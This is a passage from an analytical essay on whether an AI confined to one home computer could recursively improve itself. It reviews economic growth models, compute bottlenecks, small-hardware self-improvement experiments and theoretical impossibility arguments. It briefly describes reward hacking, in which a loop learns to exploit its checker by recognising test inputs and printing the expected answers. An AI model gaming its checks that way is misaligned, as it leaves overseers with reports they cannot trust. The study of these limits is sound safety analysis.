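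Some of his reasons are doubts about the economic estimates, which come from messy data. In that data the ratio of workers to equipment changed by a factor of about 2, but an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also use the number of workers, without adjusting for how clever or fast they are. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone in a laboratory were as good as its best employee. These doubts apply equally to one computer, but they only show that ρ is uncertain.

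Davidson also thought it implausible that the maximum would be below 10 times. He had in mind what a vast number of AI researchers could do in a laboratory, such as optimising every piece of software, running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. A home computer has much less to gain from this because its experiments are already tiny and it doesn't have that many researchers.

Davidson's argument from long-run growth has the same problem. Over decades, firms reorganise to make good use of whatever they have in abundance, so ρ is closer to 0 than it is over a single year. He suggested that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks. But a home computer has no abundance of thinking to reorganise around, because thinking takes processor time away from experiments.

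*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many separate tasks that share a fixed amount of compute. In this model, the self-improvement loop needs the AI both to become more efficient and to learn new tasks. With efficiency gains alone, progress is limited by the tasks the AI can't do, while learning new tasks without becoming more efficient only spreads the same compute more thinly. Efficiency was the weaker of the two kinds of progress in 80% of the sampled cases.

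Davidson's point about efficient experiments holds up much better on one computer. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same processor can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability, so the supply of experiments can grow even though the hardware is fixed. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson answered that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller ones. He added that training runs have grown so fast over the past ten years that the world now has enough computing power for fewer experiments near full size, yet progress hasn't slowed.

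He gave most weight to the idea that AI can be improved in several ways and only one has to work. Some of them suit a home computer, such as extrapolating from small experiments or improving the software around a model. But the computer's small supply of compute limits how fast it can improve. The maximum pace is proportional to K, so a computer with 1/100,000 of the laboratory's compute has 1/100,000 of its maximum pace. At ρ = −0.2, that is about 0.03% of the laboratory's present pace. If the laboratory doubles efficiency every 0.6 years, the home computer would need about 1,900 years per doubling, even with unlimited intelligence. If the pace rises only with the square root of Y, as it would with λ = 0.5, the fastest doubling takes about 34 years. More efficient experiments would raise the maximum pace as the software improved.

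Davidson expected compute to limit progress mostly in the later stages of an explosion. Ten times as much thinking raises the pace of progress 2.8 times at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 times at ρ = 0, but 100,000 times as much raises it 20 times at ρ = −0.2 and 316 times at ρ = 0. Despite the bottlenecks, he put the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. He defined this as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (actual computation multiplied by software efficiency) in less than a year, without more hardware.

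This is a demanding definition. In the worked example with λ = 0.5, the laboratory takes more than six years to gain its first five orders of magnitude, and the home computer takes about 2,000. Davidson's estimate is also for AI companies that keep all their existing hardware, and his formula suggests a much lower number for one gaming PC.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily thinking can replace compute from how AI companies spend their money. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by shifting heavily towards compute, then compute and researchers must be good substitutes, but if they keep the mix about the same, research must require both.

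The study uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It plots the ratio of research compute to staff against the ratio of wages to compute prices, both on logarithmic scales, and fits a line. The slope is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, compute and staff are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can do.

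The first version of the analysis gave σ = 2.58, which makes thinking and experiments strong substitutes. The second assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. Compute has become cheaper, but training runs have grown so much that each such experiment has become more expensive. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

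In the growth model, if σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as before. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu considered a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

Neither result is certain. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training every year. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the second result could be badly wrong. The first result fell from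 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. That is below the dividing line of 1, but too close to distinguish from it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, treats the question as unsettled.

An experiment nearly as large as a home computer's largest training run would be small for a laboratory, but it takes a large share of the home computer's time. If the computer spends half of each year training its next model, it has time for one experiment of the same size, or a thousand experiments a thousandth as large. Better algorithms don't change this trade-off, because they improve the experiment and the final run equally. Training the next model for only a month would leave eleven months for experiments, but the model would probably be worse.

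### Whether today's loops sustain themselves

The growth model needs values for λ and β that nobody has measured well. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to avoid this problem by following one improvement around the loop. They asked how much a gain in one generation of AI adds to the next, and multiplied three quantities together:

- the return to research, or how much faster efficiency grows when research effort grows faster
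- the increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the increase in the index from better algorithms

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more people or hardware. The first quantity is the same as λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both had roughly tripled each year, so the ratio was about 1, a little below the 1.2 in the worked example. For the third quantity they used 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index.

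The second quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. On these figures, Anthropic's loop would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made its research at least about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, researchers hadn't established that AI made programmers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers said it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point, though the fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high. At 9%, each point gained in one generation leads to just over half a point in the next, so the gains fade. However, Cunningham and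 colleagues expected the percentage to rise as models improved, and they didn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold of 15% depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, which give very different thresholds in the same formula if research effort still triples each year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Source | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
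|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | Epoch's best guess, all kinds of software progress | 2.1 | 7% |

If Epoch's best guess is right, the threshold falls to 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. The first row is more relevant to a home computer, which can do only small training runs, and the threshold in that row is nearly five times the estimated gain. The computer also starts with a weaker model. Open-weight models have recently averaged 8 points behind the best. If the computer's model is that far behind, then at 9% per point it is only about half as useful for research.

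Cunningham and colleagues illustrated the danger of small runs with an extreme example. Suppose better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to take advantage of them:

C = min(A, T) · T

With training compute (T) fixed at 100, capability (C) rises with algorithmic efficiency (A) until A reaches 100, then stays at 10,000. Any later discovery, however large, would not increase capability on the same machine.

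But they also gave a reason for optimism about fixed hardware. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they kept building larger computers and had little reason to look for other algorithms. An AI that could never get more compute would have a strong reason to search for algorithms that make better use of small runs, and the 1.5-fold yearly gain in the table might underestimate what it could find. This is plausible, though many people have already looked for such algorithms.

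Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall because the AI is good at improving only part of the software. If two steps each take half of the computation and the AI can improve only one, it can at most double overall efficiency. Some parts also have a low limit of their own. For example, code that already uses half of a processor's speed can become at most twice as fast. An AI on a single computer is likely to do best where it can check its results quickly, such as in speeding up its own programs, but these parts often have the least room to improve.

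For an AI company, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. This could make the company's progress self-sustaining even if the software loop alone is too weak, but a confined computer has only the software loop.

### Hardware and the threshold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expressed the balance between feedback and difficulty as one number:

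R = χ·a / σ

In this formula, the feedback strength a is how much a better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one generation to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. With no losses and no delay, R is the λ/β of the growth model.

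In Burtsev's basic model, more compute speeds up progress but doesn't change R. One home computer could therefore be above the threshold of R = 1 and still improve too slowly for anyone to notice. Losing part of each potential gain may be a bigger problem. If λ/β is 1.2, the machine has to keep more than about 83% of each gain for R to stay above 1. An AI that can't test its ideas at full scale could easily lose more than the other 17% by rejecting good ideas or adopting bad ones.

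Isolation would be a bigger disadvantage for the AI. Burtsev showed that a group of laboratories can be above the threshold for accelerating progress even if each one alone is below it, because they build on each other's discoveries. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.8 alone, and each gains 0.3 from the other's work. Together they have an R of 1.1, and progress accelerates. If they stop sharing, both fall back to 0.8.

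Even above the threshold, acceleration may not last. In most of Burtsev's scenarios, progress gets harder as a research approach nears its limits, until R drops below 1 again. Strong feedback can still produce a lot of progress before that happens. Getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years in the scenario without feedback and less than six months in the one with the strongest feedback. Burtsev chose these numbers to show different kinds of behaviour, so they aren't evidence of which is likely.

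He also considered what happens if software gets ahead of hardware. He assumed for illustration that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, after allowing for better algorithms. He then compared three cases, in which the compute available when the software reached human level was 8, 2 or 0.75 times what human-level AI needs. Available compute grew by about 28% a year in each case. Hardware caused no delay at 8 times. It delayed superintelligence at 2 times, and both human-level AI and superintelligence at 0.75 times.

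Compute doesn't grow on a confined computer, so delays from waiting for more of it become permanent. On Burtsev's capability scale, superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of human-level AI. A machine with 8 times the compute of human-level AI would get about 45% of the way from human level to superintelligence. With twice the compute it would get 15% of the way, and with 0.75 times it would stop just short of human level. To go further, it would have to find software that reduced the hundredfold requirement.

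## What self-improvement experiments on small hardware have found

Premise 3 requires a confined system to find better software on its own, with each gain speeding the next. By 2026, researchers had built many small loops of this general kind. A language model proposes a change, a test scores the result, and a program keeps the change if the score goes up. The change may be to a prompt, training code or a network's parameters.

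### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) runs a loop of experiments that other people soon adapted for their own machines. An AI agent edits one file of code, which contains a small language model's design and its whole training procedure, and may change any of it. The program then trains the model for exactly five minutes and tests it on unseen text. If the result is better, the agent keeps its edit. Otherwise, it discards the edit and tries something else. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

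The test measures validation bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the unseen text using the model's predictions. Better predictions lower this number. The measure doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens, so the agent can fairly compare very different designs.

Karpathy's own runs reportedly lowered bits per byte from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or 2.8%, over 126 experiments. A longer series of about 700 experiments reportedly produced about 20 improvements, or about one for every 35 proposals. The project's README file contains neither result, so these figures need some caution.

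This loop relied on more than a consumer computer. Karpathy tested it on an H100, a data-centre processor, and told users to start "Claude/Codex or whatever you want" as the agent. Claude and Codex normally run on a cloud provider's hardware. The loop also improves only the small model, not the agent. The agent proposes every experiment, however good the small model gets, and a person writes the agent's instructions.

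The software company Red Hat (2026) ran autoresearch on its own platform for more than 20 hours, with Claude Opus as the agent, and completed 198 experiments without human intervention. The agent found that taking more training steps in each five-minute run consistently beat using a larger model. This result depends on the hardware. Red Hat's H100 completed 943 steps per run, while an older data-centre card completed only 384. An RTX 5090 might complete about 200, so a different design could work better there. For this reason, Karpathy warned that results from different machines aren't comparable.

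For smaller computers, he suggested making the problem easier, with a shallower model, a smaller vocabulary and simple children's stories as training text. A gaming PC could also run the original problem, but more slowly. Five minutes of H100 arithmetic takes an RTX 5090 about 24 minutes. A local model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before each experiment, at 80 tokens per second, would add about four minutes. The PC could then do about 50 experiments a day. If one in 35 helped, it would find one or two improvements a day at first, assuming the local model's ideas were as good as a cloud model's.

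*LocalPilot* adapts autoresearch to a single graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory and uses local models. It can search by trial and error alone, or have a small web-browsing model look up research papers for ideas. The paper search keeps the computation on one machine but brings in other people's discoveries, so any gains from it would be weaker evidence for premise 3.

### A loop on one Apple computer

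In *Local-First RSI*, Kong (2026) built a loop that ran entirely on a computer with Apple's M5 Max chip, and presented it as the first to do so on Apple's consumer hardware. An open-weight model with 8 billion parameters rewrote a compaction prompt, which tells a model how to condense text. A model with 4 billion parameters then followed the new prompt on a set of test cases. A fixed program compared the outputs with stored answers and gave a score of up to 2.0.

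A higher score can be luck, because a model's score can vary even with the same prompt. Kong's program therefore compared the old and new prompts on each test case separately. If a new prompt makes no difference, it is as likely to score lower on a given case as higher. The program can randomly flip the signs of the differences many times and count how often the total is at least as large as the real one. If all eight cases in a test improve, for example, only one of the 256 possible combinations of signs gives a total that large, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

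An earlier version pooled all the old scores and all the new ones before comparing them. The difference between easy and hard cases then hid real improvements, and the loop stalled.

Kong ran the loop nine times, using three random seeds for each of three settings that gave the 8-billion-parameter model different information. The original prompt scored 0.650. Among runs that kept at least two changes, all scored between 1.6 and 2.0, or 2.5 to 3.1 times the original score, and each kept change took about 21 minutes.

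The computer could in theory make 68 such improvements a day, at 21 minutes each. But the maximum score is 2.0, so even a much better prompt can't score higher than that. Going from 0.650 to 2.0 is a gain of 1.35 points, and Kong found that scores could vary by 0.3 to 0.4 points on rescoring, which leaves room for only about four clearly distinguishable steps. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, calls improvement against fixed outside criteria "bounded" and contrasts it with an open-ended kind in which a system can also change how it improves.

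A harder test would give the loop more to do, but it wouldn't make the 8-billion-parameter model better at proposing prompts. A memory of summaries of earlier attempts was the only thing Kong's loop carried from round to round that might have helped with this. Kong couldn't show that the summaries added anything once the model had seen the exact text of its failures. Without that text, the model ran out of useful ideas.

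A commenter on *It's not that hard to build recursively self-improving AI*, a LessWrong post about a similar method, called this kind of progress iterative rather than recursive and expected it to be "linear" because the ability to improve stays the same. Kong's result shows that a home computer can run every part of a simple improvement loop. This is progress toward the weakest claim about such machines, but it doesn't show any acceleration.

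### What the machine can check

Kong also tested whether a local AI could act as the judge. Across three trials, the loop had to choose between a genuine improvement and a total of 11 decoys designed to fool a grader. A 32-billion-parameter model running on the computer kept 8 of the decoys and never selected the genuine improvement. The fixed program rejected every decoy and selected the genuine improvement each time.

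These three trials tested only one judge, and a better model or more careful instructions might do much better. Still, an unreliable judge is a serious problem for a confined AI, which has no access to a stronger model. If the judge and the proposer make the same error about a task, the loop will keep changes that make the error worse.

Fixed checking programs have their own weaknesses. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on how to generate them, points out that a loop accepts its checker's verdicts without question. If the checker has a flaw, the loop gets better at exploiting it, a failure known as reward hacking. For example, a loop told to make a program pass its tests might produce one that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. The loop also can't take on a task until somebody writes a checker for it, and an AI that writes its own checker has no finished attempts to test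 it on.

A home computer can reliably check whether a program runs faster, a proof is valid or a network predicts unseen text better, but not whether a research direction is promising. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which describes a system that improves its data, its surrounding software and its model, concludes that a system can improve itself only as far as it can verify the results. It also makes the much stronger claim that "no loop creates capability" and that every real addition comes from outside. AlphaZero is a good counterexample because it learned its games starting from only the rules. The claim is more plausible for facts about the physical world.

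### Luck that looks like improvement

Even a reliable test can show false progress if a self-improvement loop uses it too often. Suppose an AI writes 20 equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 50%. On a test of 16 questions, the best-scoring prompt will typically score about 23 percentage points above that. On 256 questions, the gap shrinks to about 6 points. A loop that keeps the best-scoring prompt each time will therefore record progress even if the prompts are not improving.

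*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this effect. In one experiment, a model with 27 billion parameters wrote prompts for a model with 4 billion, and existing optimisation software chose between the prompts. Both models are small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. With 16 test questions, one optimiser estimated a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, a benchmark in which the model sorts questions by type, but the real gain on other questions was 19.2. On Banking77, which uses bank customers' queries, the optimiser estimated a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2, too small to distinguish from zero.

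In another experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, both rewrote its instruction and carried out the task. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, it gained 37 to 39 points on TREC and 13 to 15 on Banking77. The first rewrite produced 90% to 112% of the final gain. This share could exceed 100% because later rewrites sometimes lowered the score. Of those later rewrites, only 7% on one benchmark and 20% on the other beat the instruction they were meant to replace.

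The researchers also started the loop from a good instruction that an earlier run had produced. On TREC, only 5% of the rewrites improved on it, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 14 points. On Banking77, 45% improved on it, but only 5% by more than 2 points. The large gain from starting with a one-sentence instruction therefore came mostly from repairing a poor instruction.

More ambitious systems can stop improving nearly as quickly. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that works in sessions of several rounds, on problems that include chip design and quantum circuits. Every improvement came in the first or second round of its session. The agent was also expensive to run. For one proposal, it worked for 40 minutes and read 2.1 million tokens, which cost $7.15.

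Using several models may help a loop avoid repeating the same ideas. *Diversity over Scale* (2026) tested this on competitions in which an AI improves a program while the models' parameters stay fixed. It combined five small open-weight models from Alibaba, Mistral AI, IBM, Google and Meta, which had learned from different data and tended to make different mistakes. The group finished 25% above the average of its five members working alone, but only matched the best member. Its main benefits were that it cost 63% as much as the best member and didn't require knowing in advance which model was best. A home computer could do something similar by storing several models on its drive and loading them in turn.

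### Loops that change the model

In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, changed its own parameters rather than a prompt. It wrote short programs that made small additions to them, much like those that LoRA trains. In each generation, a fixed test compared eight candidate edits with the current model. If an edit passed, the edited model wrote the next round of programs.

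This is closer to a seed AI than autoresearch is, because each accepted change affects the system that proposes the next one. The method also needs much less memory than ordinary training. Most of the work is answering test problems, and running a model of this size at 4 bits takes about 15 GB, which fits on an RTX 4090. Fully training it would take 432 GB at 16 bytes per parameter.

Over five generations, accuracy on the test used to select the edits rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. On problems not used to select edits, it rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. Only 1.45 of the 2.5 points carried over, which is probably another case of the winner's curse. If the model kept gaining 0.29 points per generation, it would need about 42 more generations to reach 90%. The rise in accuracy doesn't show that the edited model had become better at writing edits.

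Much larger gains are possible. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B by having it learn from its own answers. The table shows the model's average accuracy on four sets of math competition problems. The last column gives the average answer length divided by the accuracy.

| Training step | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Tokens per correct answer |
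|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 21.39% | 3,548 | 16,600 |
| 10 | 25.90% | 4,585 | 17,700 |
| 20 | 42.64% | 7,463 | 17,500 |
| 30 | 66.39% | 15,877 | 23,900 |
| 50 | 65.21% | 20,050 | 30,700 |

Accuracy tripled in 30 steps and then fell slightly, while the answers kept getting longer. By step 30, the model took 4.5 times as long to answer a question, so the same computer produced fewer correct answers per day than at the start. The extra time is still worthwhile if the model can now solve problems that it could never solve before.

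Some of the gain may also come from abilities the model already had. Alibaba built Qwen3-14B with an optional mode for reasoning at length, which was switched off in these tests. Training that encourages longer answers could restore much of that ability.

*Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) describes this kind of limit more directly. Without being given correct answers, a model with at most 8 billion parameters improves its own solutions to mathematics problems step by step, then trains on the improved versions so that it can reach them sooner. Across five benchmarks, the trained model beat the original by 13.89% on average. The paper describes the training as moving the model towards its "infinite-step refinement limit", the result it would approach if it revised its answers forever. A loop that only moves a model towards such a limit can make it much faster, but the gains must shrink as the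 model gets closer.

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also make it worse. *CARE* mentions model collapse, in which errors and omissions build up from one generation to the next. Suppose a fact comes up, on average, in one of every 10,000 texts that a model writes. A training set of 10,000 of its texts has a 37% chance of missing the fact, in which case a new model trained only on that set can't learn it. A machine can reduce this risk by keeping the original data, or by checking each text before using it.

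Games avoid part of this problem because their rules always determine the correct result. Cat Game Research's *Alpha Kombat* (2026) describes a network of about 50 million parameters that plays the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* against itself on one workstation. The program trains a small LoRA adapter on these games and merges it into the network, which then plays the next games. When the company published its log, the loop had completed three cycles and stored 29,400 records.

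All of this happened on one machine, and the network's parameters did change. But the company says only that each cycle produces a "strictly newer" player, not necessarily a stronger one. A convincing test would play each version against all the earlier ones, since a new version might beat its predecessor with a trick that older versions could easily counter. Even if the system mastered *Mortal Kombat*, it would have no way to redesign its own training.

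### Engineering without a discovery

The loops above give the AI a narrow job. *RSIGym* (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B a job more like a researcher's, which was to improve a system that itself ran on Qwen3.8-27B. The model trained new versions, compared them and submitted the one it rated best. The submitted version beat the original on a trial set of six tasks, but on the full set of 37 it scored 0.5626, compared with 0.5666 for the original. That difference is too small to show that the system got worse, but there was no overall gain.

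The model completed each step of the research process but still chose badly, because six tasks were too few to judge by. More tasks would have helped but taken more computation, which is scarce on a home computer.

### What would count as compounding improvement

None of these experiments shows compounding improvement, in which each gain makes later gains easier to find. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of AI agents that write and repair skills for robots, warns that a higher final score doesn't show that a process improved itself. In the study's own loop, the skills improved, but the AI that wrote them stayed the same. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that a system must revise the mechanism it uses to make revisions and then use the new mechanism in later rounds.

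*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey, reports that some systems have recursively improved themselves in limited settings. It found no study that established reliably accelerating improvement.

To test whether a self-improving system on a home computer gets better at improving software, researchers could save every version of it. After a year, they could reset the software it works on to its original state and give the oldest and newest versions a month each on the same machine. Both would have the same easy improvements available, so if the newest version got further, it would have become better at improving software. Both would have to start without any record of the improvements already found, or the newest could simply repeat them.

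Passing this test would show that feedback exists, but not that it is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. To show that, each doubling of efficiency in the original run would have to take less time than the last. If the doublings took 60, 50, 42 and 35 days, for example, progress would be accelerating as premise 3 requires. If they took 60, 72 and 86 days, the machine would still be improving itself, but premise 3 would not hold.

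Benchmark percentages are a poor measure for this purpose because they can't exceed 100. The time or computation needed for a fixed piece of work is a better measure because it could keep halving for many rounds. The result would also have to hold on tasks the loop had never used for selection, and in several independent runs, since one lucky discovery can make a few rounds look like acceleration. The one machine would have to do all the proposing, training and judging, without downloading new models or papers along the way.

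*RSI-Env* (2026) resembles a self-improving AI on a single computer in some respects. A model and its surrounding software try to improve themselves over up to ten three-hour rounds, and each accepted version conducts the later rounds. For comparison, other runs use a fixed outside model, such as GPT-6 Astra, to make the improvements. But the experiment uses a cluster of 64 data-centre GPUs. Thirty hours of work on that cluster would take 80 days on one of its GPUs, if a single GPU had enough memory for the job.

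The test should also count the tokens used in the search. *The RSI Tax* (2026) uses its title as a name for the tokens that an AI agent spends on improving itself instead of doing its tasks. Suppose a home AI uses a million tokens to find a change that cuts the average task from 100,000 tokens to 90,000. At 39 tokens per second, the search takes about seven hours. The AI then has to finish 100 tasks, which takes nearly three days at 90,000 tokens each, to save as many tokens as the search used. If the next change takes twice as many tokens to find and saves half as many per task, the AI has to finish 400 tasks to make up for the search.

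## Arguments that it cannot happen at all

Neither small-scale experiments nor larger ones have produced compounding improvement. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, and that every experiment designed to produce it gained a little over one or two cycles and then levelled off. This is a fair reason for doubt, but for most of those sixty years no consumer computer could hold even a small language model, so the early failures are weak evidence about a gaming PC from 2026. El Louadi also noted that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. But MMLU scores are percentages, so gains have to shrink as models approach 100.

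A record of failures can make success look unlikely. An argument that success is impossible also has to cover programs nobody has written yet.

### Complexity from a simpler program

The most mathematical argument uses Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce them.

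Suppose a program p reads some data d and prints x. Then p and d together already describe x, so:

K(x) ≤ length of p + length of d + a small overhead

A sealed machine can't write an improved AI much more complex than its own program and stored data. Yampolskiy included this argument in his survey of possible limits, along with a tighter bound by Mahoney. If a program repeatedly rewrites itself without outside input, anyone can reconstruct version n from the first version and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. A program that rewrote itself a billion times could therefore gain only about 30 bits of complexity, roughly the space needed to store four letters of text.

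The inequality is correct, but it implies a limit on intelligence only if a more capable program must be more complex. Board games show that it doesn't have to be.

Noughts and crosses has more than 4,000 positions in which a player has to move, and a list of the best move in each would take over 2,000 bytes. But a program of a few hundred bytes can play perfectly by storing the rules and trying every continuation to the end. Measured by program length, perfect play is therefore hardly more complex than random play. The same method would also play Go perfectly, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move.

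Learning can replace most of that search. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky used the example of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games and reached a vastly superhuman level in three days. Training greatly improved its skill but added very little complexity, because someone with the original program and the random numbers it used could regenerate all of the finished network's millions of parameters.

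This is possible because Kolmogorov complexity ignores time. A program that needs a trillion years to answer a question can have the same complexity as one that answers in a second, and self-improvement largely consists of getting from the first to the second. (AlphaGo Zero needed far more hardware than a home computer has, but the inequality doesn't depend on hardware.)

The bound also leaves a lot of room on a modern machine. A Mac with 512 GB of memory can hold about 4 trillion bits, several times Byrnes's estimate of 100 GB or less for everything a person knows.

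*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. It accepts that a short program can generate endless complexity, for example by printing every possible string in turn. Such a program would eventually print the code of a superintelligence, along with countless faulty variants, but it would have no way to pick out the correct one. The paper's theorem rules out only a fixed, closed system selecting and carrying out a course of development in which each step needs information missing from the system's history. The theorem is close to true by definition, so it limits self-improvement only if self-improvement needs such steps. Finding a faster algorithm doesn't, because a machine can in principle compute it from what it already has.

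Below von Neumann's threshold, machines can build only simpler machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring this threshold by complexity, as the length of the shortest description of a machine that can reproduce itself. By that measure, any home computer is far above the threshold, since programs of under 100 characters can print their own source code. But those programs never print anything better than themselves, so the measure probably doesn't capture what von Neumann meant.

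Yampolskiy also sketched a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting was part of solving the problem, so the program could solve it all along, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same reasoning would prove that a student can't learn calculus. The proof fails because "can't solve" can mean either "can never solve" or "can't solve in a useful time". A program that needs 1,000 years to solve a problem directly might, without contradiction, spend one year writing a successor that solves it in an hour.

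### Recognising a better version

A self-improving machine has to recognise improvements, and some of the other limits in Yampolskiy's survey concern this step. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given kind of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. Yampolskiy pointed out that this applies to arbitrary programs, not to ones designed for a purpose. A machine can also reject any candidate it can't assess. It will miss some improvements this way, but it doesn't need to find them all.

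Löb's theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful, consistent mathematical system can't prove its own soundness. A machine that switched to a successor only after proving the successor's reasoning sound might therefore never switch. It could rely on tests instead, as the loops on small hardware did, but some mistakes would get through. Yampolskiy worried that harmless-looking bugs would build up over the generations until the machine misjudged its successors. This is a good reason to expect many attempts to fail, but it doesn't show that they all must.

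He also thought that nobody yet knew how a system could test for intelligence above its own level. For some tasks this is easy. A computer that could never find the two prime factors of a 600-digit number can check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying them. There is no similarly quick way to check a proposal for a year of research.

Yampolskiy's "Munchausen obstacle" is that a system may be too complex to understand itself. It is named after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A squirrel, for example, can't understand how its own brain works. And a computer that used all its memory to simulate itself would have none left to record the result. But improvement doesn't require complete self-understanding. AI researchers can't explain what most of the parameters in a large network do, yet they train better networks every year.

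Yampolskiy didn't think any of these arguments settled the matter. He expected the debate to continue until somebody either found an insurmountable obstacle or built a system that improved itself recursively.

### Facts that are not on the drive

A sealed machine can't learn a fact about the world if nothing in its memory bears on that fact. The data-processing inequality makes this precise. Let W be the world, D the data that the machine holds, and M anything the machine computes from D. Then:

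I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. No computation can produce a result that contains more information about the world than the data did.

Suppose a machine's stored data leave 1,024 drugs equally likely to be the only one that cures a disease. A superintelligence would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the right one, the same as a pharmacist. Each yes-or-no experiment can at best halve the number of candidates, so finding the drug with certainty takes at least ten experiments, and a sealed machine can't run any.

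*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) applies the inequality to language models that learn from their own output. Learning to reproduce that output can't make a model better informed, so the paper argues that this training is not in itself a way to improve. It calls this claim "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". A system could still improve if it also proposed changes and judged them by something other than how well they reproduced its current output.

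In mathematics and programming, the machine can apply such a standard itself. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs and a proof checker accepts two of them. Training on those two may make the model better at writing proofs, even though it has learned nothing new about the outside world. The machine can check much of AI research in the same way. A lack of data therefore doesn't rule out premise 3, that the machine could find far better software on its own.

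Empirical science needs experiments, but a computer with many scientific papers stored on its drive would have a partial substitute. It could train a model only on papers published before 2015, have the model predict later results, and compare the predictions with the later papers. That would test whether a new way of reasoning about chemistry works better than the old one. The stored papers couldn't supply a measurement nobody has made, and if the computer kept testing new methods on the same papers, some would eventually score well by luck.

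Yudkowsky warned that "some experience is necessary" does not imply "so much is necessary that it slows everything down". How much a machine could infer from the existing literature is unknown, and Yampolskiy listed as an open question whether recursive self-improvement can happen in isolation at all. The argument proves that some knowledge is impossible for a sealed machine to obtain, but not that the machine can't become far better than people at reasoning from the knowledge it has.

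### Compilers and civilisations

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used Yampolskiy's example of the optimising compiler in a 2021 *New Yorker* article, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Such a compiler gets faster when it compiles its own source code, but the improvement then stops.

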